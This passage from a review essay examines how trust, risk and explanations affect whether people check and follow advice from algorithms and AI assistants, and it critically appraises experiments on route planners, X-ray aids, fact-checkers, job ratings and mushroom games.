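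*Assessing technology in the absence of proof* (de Vries, van den Berg and Midden, 2015) reports three more experiments on a route planner, again without letting users find out whether its routes were any good. In the first, the effect of an endorsement on trust depended on how the planner behaved. In the second, only consistent routes overrode the endorsement, as in 2003. In the third, sensible-looking routes raised trust, but the difference between consistent and inconsistent planners mostly remained.

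Participants staked credits in these experiments too, and here the researchers used the stakes, alongside ratings, to measure trust. This is a sensible measure because people lose credits if they stake them on a bad route, but it also means that they chose their own level of risk. The experiments are good evidence that watching a machine work can outweigh its reputation. Neither these experiments nor the 2003 study tested whether people watch more carefully when they have more to lose.

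### Wanting to know more about a risk

Researchers in risk communication have tested that link more directly. Griffin, Dunwoody and Neuwirth (1999), in *Proposed Model of the Relationship of Risk Information Seeking and Processing*, set out seven factors that might explain why some people look for information about a health risk and others do not. They include a person's feelings about the risk, her capacity to learn, and the social pressure she feels to be informed. *Information insufficiency*, the factor that draws most on Chaiken, is the gap between what a person thinks she knows about a risk and what she thinks she needs to know to deal with it.

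This gap is about knowledge, so its link to trust is less direct. Someone who knows nothing about pensions may feel no need to learn, because she is happy to leave the matter to an adviser. Luhmann thought that trust reduces the need for knowledge in this way. If she stops trusting the adviser, she suddenly needs to know more, although her knowledge of pensions hasn't changed.

Griffin, Powell and colleagues (2004), in *Testing the Robustness of a Risk Information Processing Model*, found that people with a larger gap looked for information more actively, thought about it more systematically and were less likely to avoid it. These are correlations, and interest in a subject could both lead people to look for information and convince them they have much to learn.

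*Information Insufficiency and Information Seeking* reports an experiment that tried to change both how much people felt they needed to know and how much they felt they already knew about radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses. To change the first, the researchers varied the social distance of the risk in the information they gave. To change the second, they gave information about ways of coping with radon. People in the condition meant to make them feel they needed to know more said they were more willing to look for further information, but the information about coping made no difference. If only the gap between the two amounts mattered, both changes should have affected people's willingness to look.

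Pooled results suggest that a shortfall in confidence only partly explains why people seek information. *Risk Information Seeking and Processing Model* (2014), a meta-analysis, reports that two factors alone, current knowledge and social expectations, account for much of the variation in whether people do so. In *Reduced Risk Information Seeking Model (RISK)* (2022), a meta-analysis of 50 studies, social expectations had the largest effect, ahead of the sufficiency threshold and current knowledge. People look things up partly because they think others expect them to. A junior doctor might check a diagnostic aid's suggestion because her consultant will ask whether she did, even if she is sure the aid is right.

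The 2022 analysis supports a role for risk. The threshold and current knowledge were both more strongly linked to information seeking when people saw the risk as personally relevant. The link with current knowledge was also stronger in studies whose participants perceived more risk.

Shakeri, Evangelopoulos and Zavalina, in *The interplay between knowledge gap and perceived risk*, found something similar in 289 responses to a survey built on eight imaginary situations. When they treated perceived risk and the knowledge gap as separate influences, each was associated with more motivation to seek information. When they allowed the two to interact, the model fitted better, and the knowledge gap no longer had a significant effect of its own. This is plausible, since the driver does not know how many bridges her town has but will never look it up, because nothing depends on the answer. But Shakeri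 and colleagues use Sitkin and Pablo's definition of risk, which is about uncertainty and so overlaps with the knowledge gap. Part of the interaction could come from asking about nearly the same thing twice.

Dunwoody and Griffin (2015), in *Risk Information Seeking and Processing Model*, point out that most people who notice a gap say they would like to know more, but circumstances limit how many go on to look. They cite an account by Chaffee in which people weigh the time and trouble a source takes against the chance that it has what they need. A doctor is likely to know the answer but is harder to see, so people overwhelmingly use the media and the internet. People who are badly frightened by a risk and see little they can do about it may avoid information altogether. For this reason, someone whom a chatbot has reassured about a mole might avoid asking anyone else.

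### Looking longer at an X-ray

People might check advice more simply because it comes from a machine. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked people to look for broken bones in X-rays. Each image came with advice, supposedly from either an algorithm or a person. The person was a layman in one experiment and an expert radiologist in the other. In both experiments, people took longer to answer when the advice was said to come from the algorithm.

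Van Maanen and colleagues used a model of decision-making to separate the possible causes of a delay. The model treats a person as collecting evidence for "broken" and "not broken" until she has enough for one of them. She may take longer because the evidence builds up slowly, because she started out leaning towards the wrong answer, or because she demands more evidence before deciding. The researchers estimated all three from people's responses and found that only the amount of evidence demanded, called the *decision threshold*, differed. It was higher when the advice came from an algorithm.

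They conclude that people were more cautious with the algorithm but did not think it less reliable. In the terms used for the hospital drive, the trust people required rose without their actual trust falling, and this is some of the most direct evidence that this can happen. Strangely, the caution appeared even when the alternative was advice from a layman, whose opinion of an X-ray is worth very little. People may have been reacting to something unfamiliar, and nothing in the design gave a mistake worse consequences when the advice came from a machine.

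The decision threshold resembles the sufficiency threshold, but it is a quantity in a statistical model of individual responses, whereas the sufficiency threshold is how sure a person wants to feel. People also checked only in a modest sense, because they spent longer on the same picture and did not consult anything new.

### Whether people who trust less check more

If doubt leads people to check, those who trust an adviser least should check it most. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, looked for this pattern among 208 people who judged an AI fact-checker. Each participant saw eight claims, each with the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Two of the three groups also saw a written explanation. Participants could click to open two documents behind each verdict. They then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research, and ticked the information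 they had based this decision on.

People who trusted the AI less ticked the documents more often (a correlation of −0.29) and the explanation less often (0.26). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." The correlations are small, and differences in trust account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in how often people ticked the documents.

Checking may also lower trust. Participants rated their trust at the end, after seeing eight verdicts, half of which the researchers had chosen to be wrong. Someone who read the documents carefully would have caught more of the errors and had good reason to trust the AI less. One participant said that a verdict that contradicted the documents made the AI seem less trustworthy.

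About two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Trust was thus associated with what people said they had relied on, in an experiment where almost everyone had looked at the documents. Warren and colleagues contrast this with studies of chatbots that link to outside sources, in which only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked the links. Here the documents were on the same screen, and this easy access probably encouraged checking more than doubt did.

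Participants who got a written explanation were also less likely to open every document. In the two groups with an explanation, 55 and 57 per cent opened them all, compared with 83 per cent of participants without one. This fits the idea that people stop checking when they feel sure enough, whether or not the explanation justifies that confidence.

One set of correlations in the study looks wrong. Across all participants, people who trusted the AI more followed its verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.425), but the reported correlation within each of the three groups is negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). This can happen when groups differ a great deal, but Warren and colleagues found no difference between the groups in trust or in how often people followed the AI. The most likely explanation is a sign error. It would not directly affect the figures for the documents, but it is a reason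 to check the data.

One survey of chatbot users, however, found almost no relation between trust and checking. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 people, most of them students and most of them daily users, how far they agreed with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it." The correlation between the answers was 0.01. Two-thirds said they double-check, and Pyae argues that regular users do so as a routine, like proofreading, whether or not they have doubts. Several respondents wrote that they trusted their chatbot and always checked it.

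The correlation of 0.01 depends on five people who gave the same answer to all ten rating questions, perhaps without reading them. Anyone who ticks "agree" every time appears both to trust and to check, which raises the correlation. Without those five it was −0.12, with a plausible range of −0.28 to 0.04. Chance could produce −0.12, but the range nearly reaches Warren and colleagues' figure. Single questions are also noisy, which weakens any correlation, as Pyae acknowledges. The survey rules out a strong link between trust and checking in this group, but not a weak one.

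There are better reasons than noise to expect a weak link between trust and checking. In theory, people should check most at middling levels of trust, and a correlation could miss this pattern because it measures only how well the answers fit a straight line. Social expectations could also matter. About 70 per cent of the respondents were students, and teachers have presumably told many of them not to copy from a chatbot without checking.

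Different people also use chatbots for different things. One student might trust her chatbot at four out of five and use it for coursework, where she wants to be very sure of the answers. Another might trust his at two and use it to think up quiz team names, where almost any answer will do. She checks and he doesn't, so in this pair more trust goes with more checking, even though both behave as the model predicts. Pyae's questions about trust and checking didn't mention a task, so the survey couldn't account for this difference.

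A defender of the threshold can point to another of Pyae's questions, which asked what kinds of output people always verify:

| Output | Share who always verify it |
|---|---|
| Factual content | 68.0% |
| Numbers | 51.6% |
| Work-related output | 47.7% |
| Creative ideas | 36.6% |

The same people treat some answers differently from others, so they are not following a fixed habit. A wrong fact can do more damage than a dull idea, so people should want more confidence in facts before they use them.

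The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the threshold is only one of several differences between facts and ideas. People may check facts because they expect chatbots to get them wrong. When Pyae asked what made them doubt a chatbot, respondents most often mentioned mathematical errors and invented references. That would mean people trust factual answers less, with no change in how sure they want to be. Facts are also easier to check. A date is either right or wrong, but it is hard to say what verifying an idea for a birthday party would involve. Finally, someone who never asks a chatbot for numbers has no reason to tick the box for checking them.

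The result for work-related output is hard to explain if the cost of a mistake sets the threshold. People should then be keenest to check what they hand to an employer, but fewer than half said they always did. The sample was mostly students, so some may have had no job to think of. Even so, the order of the table fits the ease of checking at least as well as it fits the stakes.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people the same kind of answer, equally easy to check and equally likely to be wrong, and changing only how serious a mistake would be. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people respond to false answers from AI and found none that compared riskier and safer content in the same design. Researchers typically used one kind of content throughout, such as medical questions, and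 assumed that the subject made people careful. Blanchard and colleagues also found that most studies recorded whether people relied on an answer but not whether they had doubted or checked it. Those studies therefore can't show whether someone who accepted a false answer never doubted it, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

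## How checking leads people to accept or discard the advice

Suppose the driver on her way to hospital pulls over to check the side road that her route planner suggests. Out of ten, she trusts the planner at six and needs eight. What she finds can change her trust, change how much trust she needs, or leave her where she was:

| What she finds | Held trust | Required trust | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
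| A traffic camera shows that the side road is clear | Rises to 9 | 8 | Takes it |
| The map shows that the side road soon rejoins the main road | 6 | Falls to 5 | Takes it |
| The traffic camera is out of order | 6 | 8 | Stays on the main road |
| The camera shows a lorry across the side road | Falls to 1 | 8 | Stays on the main road |

The camera shows only one road, so it mainly changes her confidence in this suggestion and may barely change her opinion of the planner. Her decision depends on the suggestion, though, so the change appears in the table as a change in held trust.

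She discards the advice whether the camera is broken or shows a lorry. When there is a lorry, this saves her from a mistake, which is the purpose of checking, but if the camera is broken and the road is clear, she gives up the quicker route for nothing.

Even a useful check can make people discard more good advice than bad. The second navigation app, for example, catches 60 per cent of bad roads and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good ones. Out of 100 suggestions from a planner that is right nine times in ten, the driver discards six bad roads and nine good ones. Checking is still worthwhile on airport runs, where a bad road has such serious consequences for her, but not on ordinary errands. To tell whether checking helped, we therefore need to know which advice was right and how serious each kind of mistake was, as well as how much advice people discarded.

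In most experiments, the extra information is a few sentences or a chart explaining the machine's advice. This explanation is usually a weaker check than a camera, because it comes from the same system as the advice. If a planner has old maps, its reasons for choosing a road will be out of date too.

### Explanations for people who doubt the adviser

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that explanations can keep people from discarding good advice. Laypeople answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose one of four diagnoses from a patient's symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated assistant's answer and how certain it was, and then gave a final answer. Afterward, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Each correct final answer earned them ten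 cents.

Doctors rated their trust before each new piece of advice, so they could not adjust the rating to fit what they did next. Their trust predicted their reliance. When the assistant disagreed with them, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise. They accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower.

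Srinivasan and Thomason then added explanations for moments of low trust. Whenever a participant's trust was four or lower, the assistant's answer appeared beside three or four sentences supporting it, which the researchers had generated with the language model GPT-4o. They ran the experiment with doctors, with laypeople whose assistant was as accurate as its stated certainty implied, and with laypeople whose assistant was overconfident. In moments of low trust, the explanations cut under-reliance by 13 to 31 per cent, and final answers became 10 to 19 per cent more accurate.

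Simply encouraging people to follow the assistant would not have helped them as much as the explanations did. On the science questions, laypeople were right 67 per cent of the time alone, and the better assistant was right 71 per cent of the time. If the assistant's mistakes were unrelated to theirs, it was right in about 55 per cent of their disagreements, so accepting its answer more often would have gained them little. The overconfident assistant was right 64 per cent of the time and, on the same assumption, in about 47 per cent of disagreements, yet explanations helped most there. People must have used the explanations to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This is plausible, because it is harder to write a convincing case for a wrong answer.

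Waiting may explain part of the gain, because participants who saw an explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering, while those who saw none could answer at once. The researchers also tried a ten-second delay on people with low trust, with a message that the AI was thinking, and it did not help. But that delay came before the advice appeared, so participants had no advice to think over while they waited.

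Showing explanations on every problem worked less well. Doctors who saw them throughout made worse final decisions than doctors who saw none. Among laypeople with the well-calibrated assistant, constant explanations increased under-reliance when trust was low. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that these participants had read too many misleading explanations. The assistant was wrong on about nine problems in 30, and each time the participant read an argument for the wrong answer and then learned it was wrong. After several of these, people may stop treating the explanations as evidence. People who saw explanations only when their trust was low read fewer of them, so they had less reason to discount them.

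The researchers did not ask participants whether they trusted the explanations, so this remains a guess. Alternatively, constant explanations may have changed who was left in the low-trust group. If they raised trust among the people who were easiest to persuade, those still at four or below would be the most stubborn and would reject more good advice, even if the explanations had harmed nobody. Constant explanations reduced mistakes at low trust in the other two settings, so the increase in under-reliance is not general.

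The same approach also works in reverse, creating doubt in people who have too little of it. When trust was above eight, the researchers added a sentence or two on why the assistant might be wrong, which cut over-reliance by 10 to 23 per cent. A forced ten-second pause after the advice appeared also helped.

In a final test, the researchers replaced the simulated assistant with a real language model, Llama 3.1, on the science questions. Showing users reasons for its answer when their trust was low and reasons against it when their trust was high reduced under-reliance from 65 to 44 per cent and over-reliance from 56 to 42 per cent. This would be difficult to apply outside a laboratory because it requires a measure of how much the user trusts the assistant. The researchers tried to infer trust from the history of right and wrong answers, but even their best estimates correlated only moderately,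 at about 0.5, with the trust people reported. A company that cared only about getting people to follow its advice could also use the method to show doubters whatever persuades them. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using it to manipulate people.

### Explanations that persuade without informing

An explanation can also raise people's trust enough for them to rely on advice that doesn't deserve it. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, had 200 people judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI. The researchers altered the AI's input data so that it was right only half the time. About half of the participants also saw a chart of how each feature of the car had affected the AI's estimate. Participants did not learn whether their answers were right.

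Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can increase harmful reliance, meaning that people abandon a right answer for wrong advice. People who saw explanations found the AI's reasoning somewhat clearer (coefficient 0.192). People who found it clearer thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both opinions were associated with more harmful switches. Clarity also had a direct effect that reduced harmful switches, perhaps because some people used the explanations to spot mistakes. Overall, though, people who found the AI clearer made more harmful switches (0.173).

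The evidence that the explanations did harm is much weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Multiplying 0.192 by 0.173 gives a tiny effect of about 0.03. Directly comparing people with and without explanations gives only slightly stronger evidence. The correlation is 0.105, or roughly 0.3 extra harmful switches per person over twelve cars, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. People who found the AI clearer also corrected more of their own wrong answers, by almost the same amount (0.174). A fairer reading is that people who felt they understood the AI followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong.

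The finding about responsibility is useful, though it is also a correlation. Someone who thinks the AI is to blame for a bad estimate expects less blame and regret for following it. This reduces the loss from wrong advice in the formula for required trust, so she needs less trust to accept the advice. An explanation might therefore persuade people to accept advice by making mistakes feel less risky, even if it doesn't improve their opinion of the adviser. Matschak and colleagues did not ask how risky each decision felt, so they could not separate this effect from the effect of trust.

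Explanations can also attract attention without changing decisions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers, wore eye-tracking glasses while they reviewed suggested changes to a shift plan. Each person saw six suggestions with short reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. With reasons, the median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8 to 23.7 per cent, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2 to 63.5 per cent. On average, people accepted 4.50 of the six suggestions with reasons and 4.44 of the six without.

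Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the plan by eye. That may not be an improvement, because a manager would notice from the plan that a change leaves two new nurses alone on a night shift. A reason such as "reduction of overstaffing" gives her a motive for the change but no way to test it. The study can't show whether participants shifted their attention from better evidence to worse, because the researchers did not record which suggestions were good. With only 16 people, it could also have missed a moderate effect on acceptance.

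### When advice clashes with what people expect

People often notice bad advice because it surprises them. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate how suitable six applicants were for a job in insurance and finance, from 0 to 100 per cent. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's rating. For three applicants the rating was accurate, and for the other three the researchers made it 40 per cent too low. After each applicant, participants said how far the rating was what they had expected and how much they trusted the algorithm:

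| Average | Accurate ratings | Ratings set too low |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at the rating, out of 5 | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust in the algorithm, out of 5 | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Distance between own rating and the algorithm's, in points | 14.7 | 26.9 |

When Hunsicker and colleagues adjusted for surprise, the difference in trust disappeared. This suggests that people trusted the algorithm less because its ratings clashed with what they saw in the CV. But participants answered the questions about surprise and trust in one sitting, so someone who already disliked the algorithm may have answered both negatively.

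Surprise explained less than half of the difference in distance. Some of the rest would appear even if people ignored the advice, because a recruiter who rates an applicant at 60 without considering the algorithm will still be close to an accurate rating and far from a low one. People in the study also partly discarded good advice, moving an average of 14.7 points away from the accurate ratings. The harm this did depends on how good those ratings were. The researchers took them from the opinions of six graduate students, while 88 of the participants had experience choosing applicants.

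The explanations in this study contained the evidence people needed to catch the errors. Half of the participants saw a chart showing how the applicant's experience, education, grades, computer skills and English had affected the rating. For the low ratings, the researchers also shifted the chart's bars downwards. One chart showed an applicant's final grade sharply lowering his rating, although his CV listed an above-average grade.

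People with charts stayed closer to the low ratings than people without them, and the charts did not make the low ratings more surprising. For accurate ratings, the charts made no clear difference. People with charts also rated their understanding of the algorithm higher, at 3.04 out of 5 against 2.58. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the presence of an explanation may have convinced people more than its content did. They had not planned to test exactly this result, but they had noted beforehand that explanations might persuade people instead of informing them. The earlier fact-checking study is consistent with this suggestion, because participants with a written explanation opened fewer of the underlying documents.

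### What people do after seeing an error

People can also check an adviser by looking at its past results, but this can lead them to discard the better adviser. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), a different paper from the German forecasting experiment with nearly the same title, reports experiments in which participants chose whether their pay would depend on the future forecasts of a statistical algorithm or of a human. Those who had first seen the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it over a worse human forecaster, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues explain that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

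A driver who has seen her planner choose badly on two trips in ten can reasonably lose some confidence in it. But if her brother's suggestions are bad on four trips in ten, the planner's errors give her no reason to switch to him. If she switches anyway, she is holding the planner to a standard that her brother doesn't meet either. The trust she needs before relying on the planner depends on what else she could do.

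The German experiment found nearly the opposite. After participants saw an algorithm and a colleague make equal errors, they gave the algorithm's advice almost as much weight as before, but gave the colleague's advice over a third less. The two results are less contradictory than they look because Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose one forecaster, while the German participants could blend the advice with their own forecast. People who lose some confidence in an algorithm can still give its advice some weight when they blend forecasts, but when they have to choose, even a small loss of confidence can lead them to reject it completely.

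People are also more forgiving of an algorithm when they can adjust its forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three later studies in which people chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts, with money depending on the result. People were willing to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Being able to correct a forecast that looks wrong may make relying on the algorithm feel less risky, even though the algorithm is no more accurate. Small adjustments may make the forecasts a little worse, but that can still be better than discarding them.

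Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer forecasting errors. The survey can't show that the algorithms were responsible, because firms that use them may also be better at forecasting in other ways.

### Changing the stakes and the explanation together

If people need more trust when more is at stake, an explanation that raises trust enough for a minor decision might not raise it enough for a serious one. Two experiments with mushrooms come close to testing this.

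de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *AI Trust*, had 211 people play a game in which they decided whether to eat or avoid each of twelve mushrooms. An AI recommended one or the other, and players learned after each decision whether it had been a good one. In the low-risk version, a player's character fell ill after eating three poisonous mushrooms. In the high-risk version, one made the character ill and a second ended the game. Everyone played once with an AI that was 96 per cent accurate in tests and once with one that was 60 per cent accurate.

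Some players saw a *feature explanation*, which showed how strongly characteristics such as smell and colour had pointed towards the recommendation. Others saw a *counterfactual explanation*, which showed how the mushroom would have had to differ for the AI to recommend the opposite. The rest saw no explanation. The share of recommendations that players followed was:

| Explanation | Accurate AI | Poor AI |
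|---|---|---|
| Feature | 93% | 75% |
| Counterfactual | 84% | 81% |
| None | 84% | 84% |

Players without an explanation followed both AIs equally often, although one was far less accurate and they saw the result of every decision. Players with feature explanations followed the accurate AI more and the poor one less, which is what a good check should produce. The check was still imperfect, because if 60 per cent of the poor AI's recommendations in the game were right, players who followed 75 per cent of them must have followed some that were wrong.

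With feature explanations, these players said they trusted both AIs more, but they followed the poor one less. De Brito Duarte and colleagues warn that explanations can create unjustified trust. The ratings support this warning, but the players' behaviour in the game is evidence against it.

Higher risk did not change how often players followed the AI. It lowered reported trust only in the poor AI, from 4.41 to 3.68 out of 7. If higher risk raised the trust players needed, we would expect the opposite pattern, with reliance falling while trust stayed the same. However, players rated their trust after the game, when bad advice might already have killed their character, so the lower ratings may reflect the greater harm the poor AI did in the high-risk version.

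The measure of reliance could also hide an effect of risk, because it combined recommendations to eat with recommendations to avoid. Higher stakes should make players less willing to follow the first kind and more willing to follow the second. Feature explanations had about the same effect on reported trust at both levels of risk, but with only about 30 to 40 players in each combination of risk and explanation, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

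In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) had 360 participants practise on five mushrooms with an AI's explanations. Some could change a mushroom's features and see how the AI's estimate changed, while others saw a fixed chart. Everyone then classified 20 more mushrooms as edible or poisonous without explanations, and could hand any of them to the AI without seeing its answer. Participants earned 15 points for a correct answer and lost either 10 or 25 for a wrong one, depending on their group. Points affected their pay.

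Neither the larger penalty nor the interactive explanations significantly changed how often people handed over a decision. The penalty result is expected, because a wrong answer carried the same penalty whether the person or the AI gave it. To test whether required trust rises with risk, the study would have needed to penalize the AI's mistakes more than the person's own, or offer a safe option such as skipping the mushroom.

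The participants used the AI too little. They made 65 per cent of the decisions themselves and got about 45 per cent of those wrong, while the AI got about 20 per cent wrong. With the larger penalty, answering alone at that error rate loses about 3 points per mushroom on average, and handing the decision to the AI gains about 7. Nearly nine in ten participants had said they knew little or nothing about identifying mushrooms. They also learned after every answer whether it was right, so they had plenty of evidence that they were struggling.

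### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

People can compare advice with their own opinion more easily if they form that opinion first, so researchers have suggested asking them to commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Trust is the Same* with 298 people who imagined working in a university's student support office. Participants used grades, fees and family background to judge whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. An AI also made a prediction for each student, and it was right about 11 and wrong about four. Half the participants saw the prediction straight away, and the rest saw it after making a first decision.

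When the AI was wrong, people who made their own decision first had about 1.6 times the odds of ending up agreeing with it, compared with people who saw its prediction straight away. Spillner and colleagues suggest that putting time into a first decision made people more open to the AI's view afterwards. Explanations made no difference to how often people accepted wrong predictions, and they affected reported trust only in combination with whether people decided first. Among people who saw explanations, those who decided first reported more trust (3.34 out of 5, against 3.09). Without explanations, deciding first made hardly any difference to trust.

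Earlier studies cited by Spillner and colleagues had found the opposite. In an experiment by Buçinca and co-authors, deciding first reduced over-reliance, and in another study, veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI less often if they had to decide first. I would not discard these results because of the new study, since all its participants saw the same 15 students and over-reliance depended on only four of them. If the AI's mistakes on those four looked especially reasonable, people who had studied the data first might have found them easier to believe. Participants also had no money at stake in their answers and knew the students only as data.

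Deciding first may affect people differently. Someone with a firm opinion can compare bad advice with it, while someone who found the case difficult may be relieved to see a definite answer. Spillner and colleagues did not ask how sure people were of their first decisions, so they could not compare these two groups.

### When checking leads to the right decision

An explanation can help people discard bad advice and keep good advice if it looks different when the advice is wrong. The explanations in the student experiment could hardly do so, because the researchers built each one from the three facts about the student that best matched the AI's prediction. If the AI wrongly predicted that a student would drop out, the explanation listed the facts that most suggested dropping out and left out the good exam results that might have made people doubt the prediction. Explanations like these will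 support a wrong answer about as well as a right one. A more useful design would include the facts that count against the prediction, as the charts for job applicants did.

People also have to understand what they are shown. Rollwagen and colleagues showed the hospital staff forecasts of how many nurses a ward would need, with a shaded band that was wider on days when the forecast was less certain, so that staff could see which forecasts to doubt. When asked on which days the forecast of care demand was most certain, the staff scored 0.38 on average, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.94 when asked which days needed action. They also felt less confident in their decisions with the band (3.94 out of 7) than without it (5.00). Lower confidence could have been useful on the uncertain days, but people who can't read the band can't tell which days those are. The counterfactual explanations in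 the mushroom game may have failed for a similar reason, since a beginner who learns that a different smell would have changed the AI's recommendation still doesn't know whether the recommendation is right.

People who can't judge the reasons for advice can still check whether it agrees with their own view, and agreement is evidence that the advice is right. In the student experiment, people were right 67 per cent of the time before they saw the AI's prediction, and the AI was right 73 per cent of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, a shared answer would be right about 85 per cent of the time, and the AI would be right in about 57 per cent of disagreements. Someone with no other information should therefore be much surer of her answer when the AI agrees with her, and should slightly prefer the AI's answer when it doesn't. In practice, people who disagreed with the AI changed their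 minds only 35 per cent of the time.

Surprise is therefore an unreliable reason to discard advice. The people rating job applicants were right to be suspicious of ratings that clashed with the CVs, because the researchers had made those ratings wrong. But if someone's adviser is better than she is, the same suspicion would often lead her to reject advice that corrects her mistakes. She can tell the two situations apart only if she has some idea of how good she and the adviser each are, and the participants who kept 65 per cent of the mushrooms to judge themselves seem to have misjudged at least one of these.

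Agreement is also weaker evidence when two opinions share a source. A person who reads the advice before forming her own view may agree with it because it influenced her. Two machines may agree because they use the same data. If the driver's second navigation app buys its traffic data from the same company as her planner, both may show a blocked road as clear, and checking will make her more confident about taking it.
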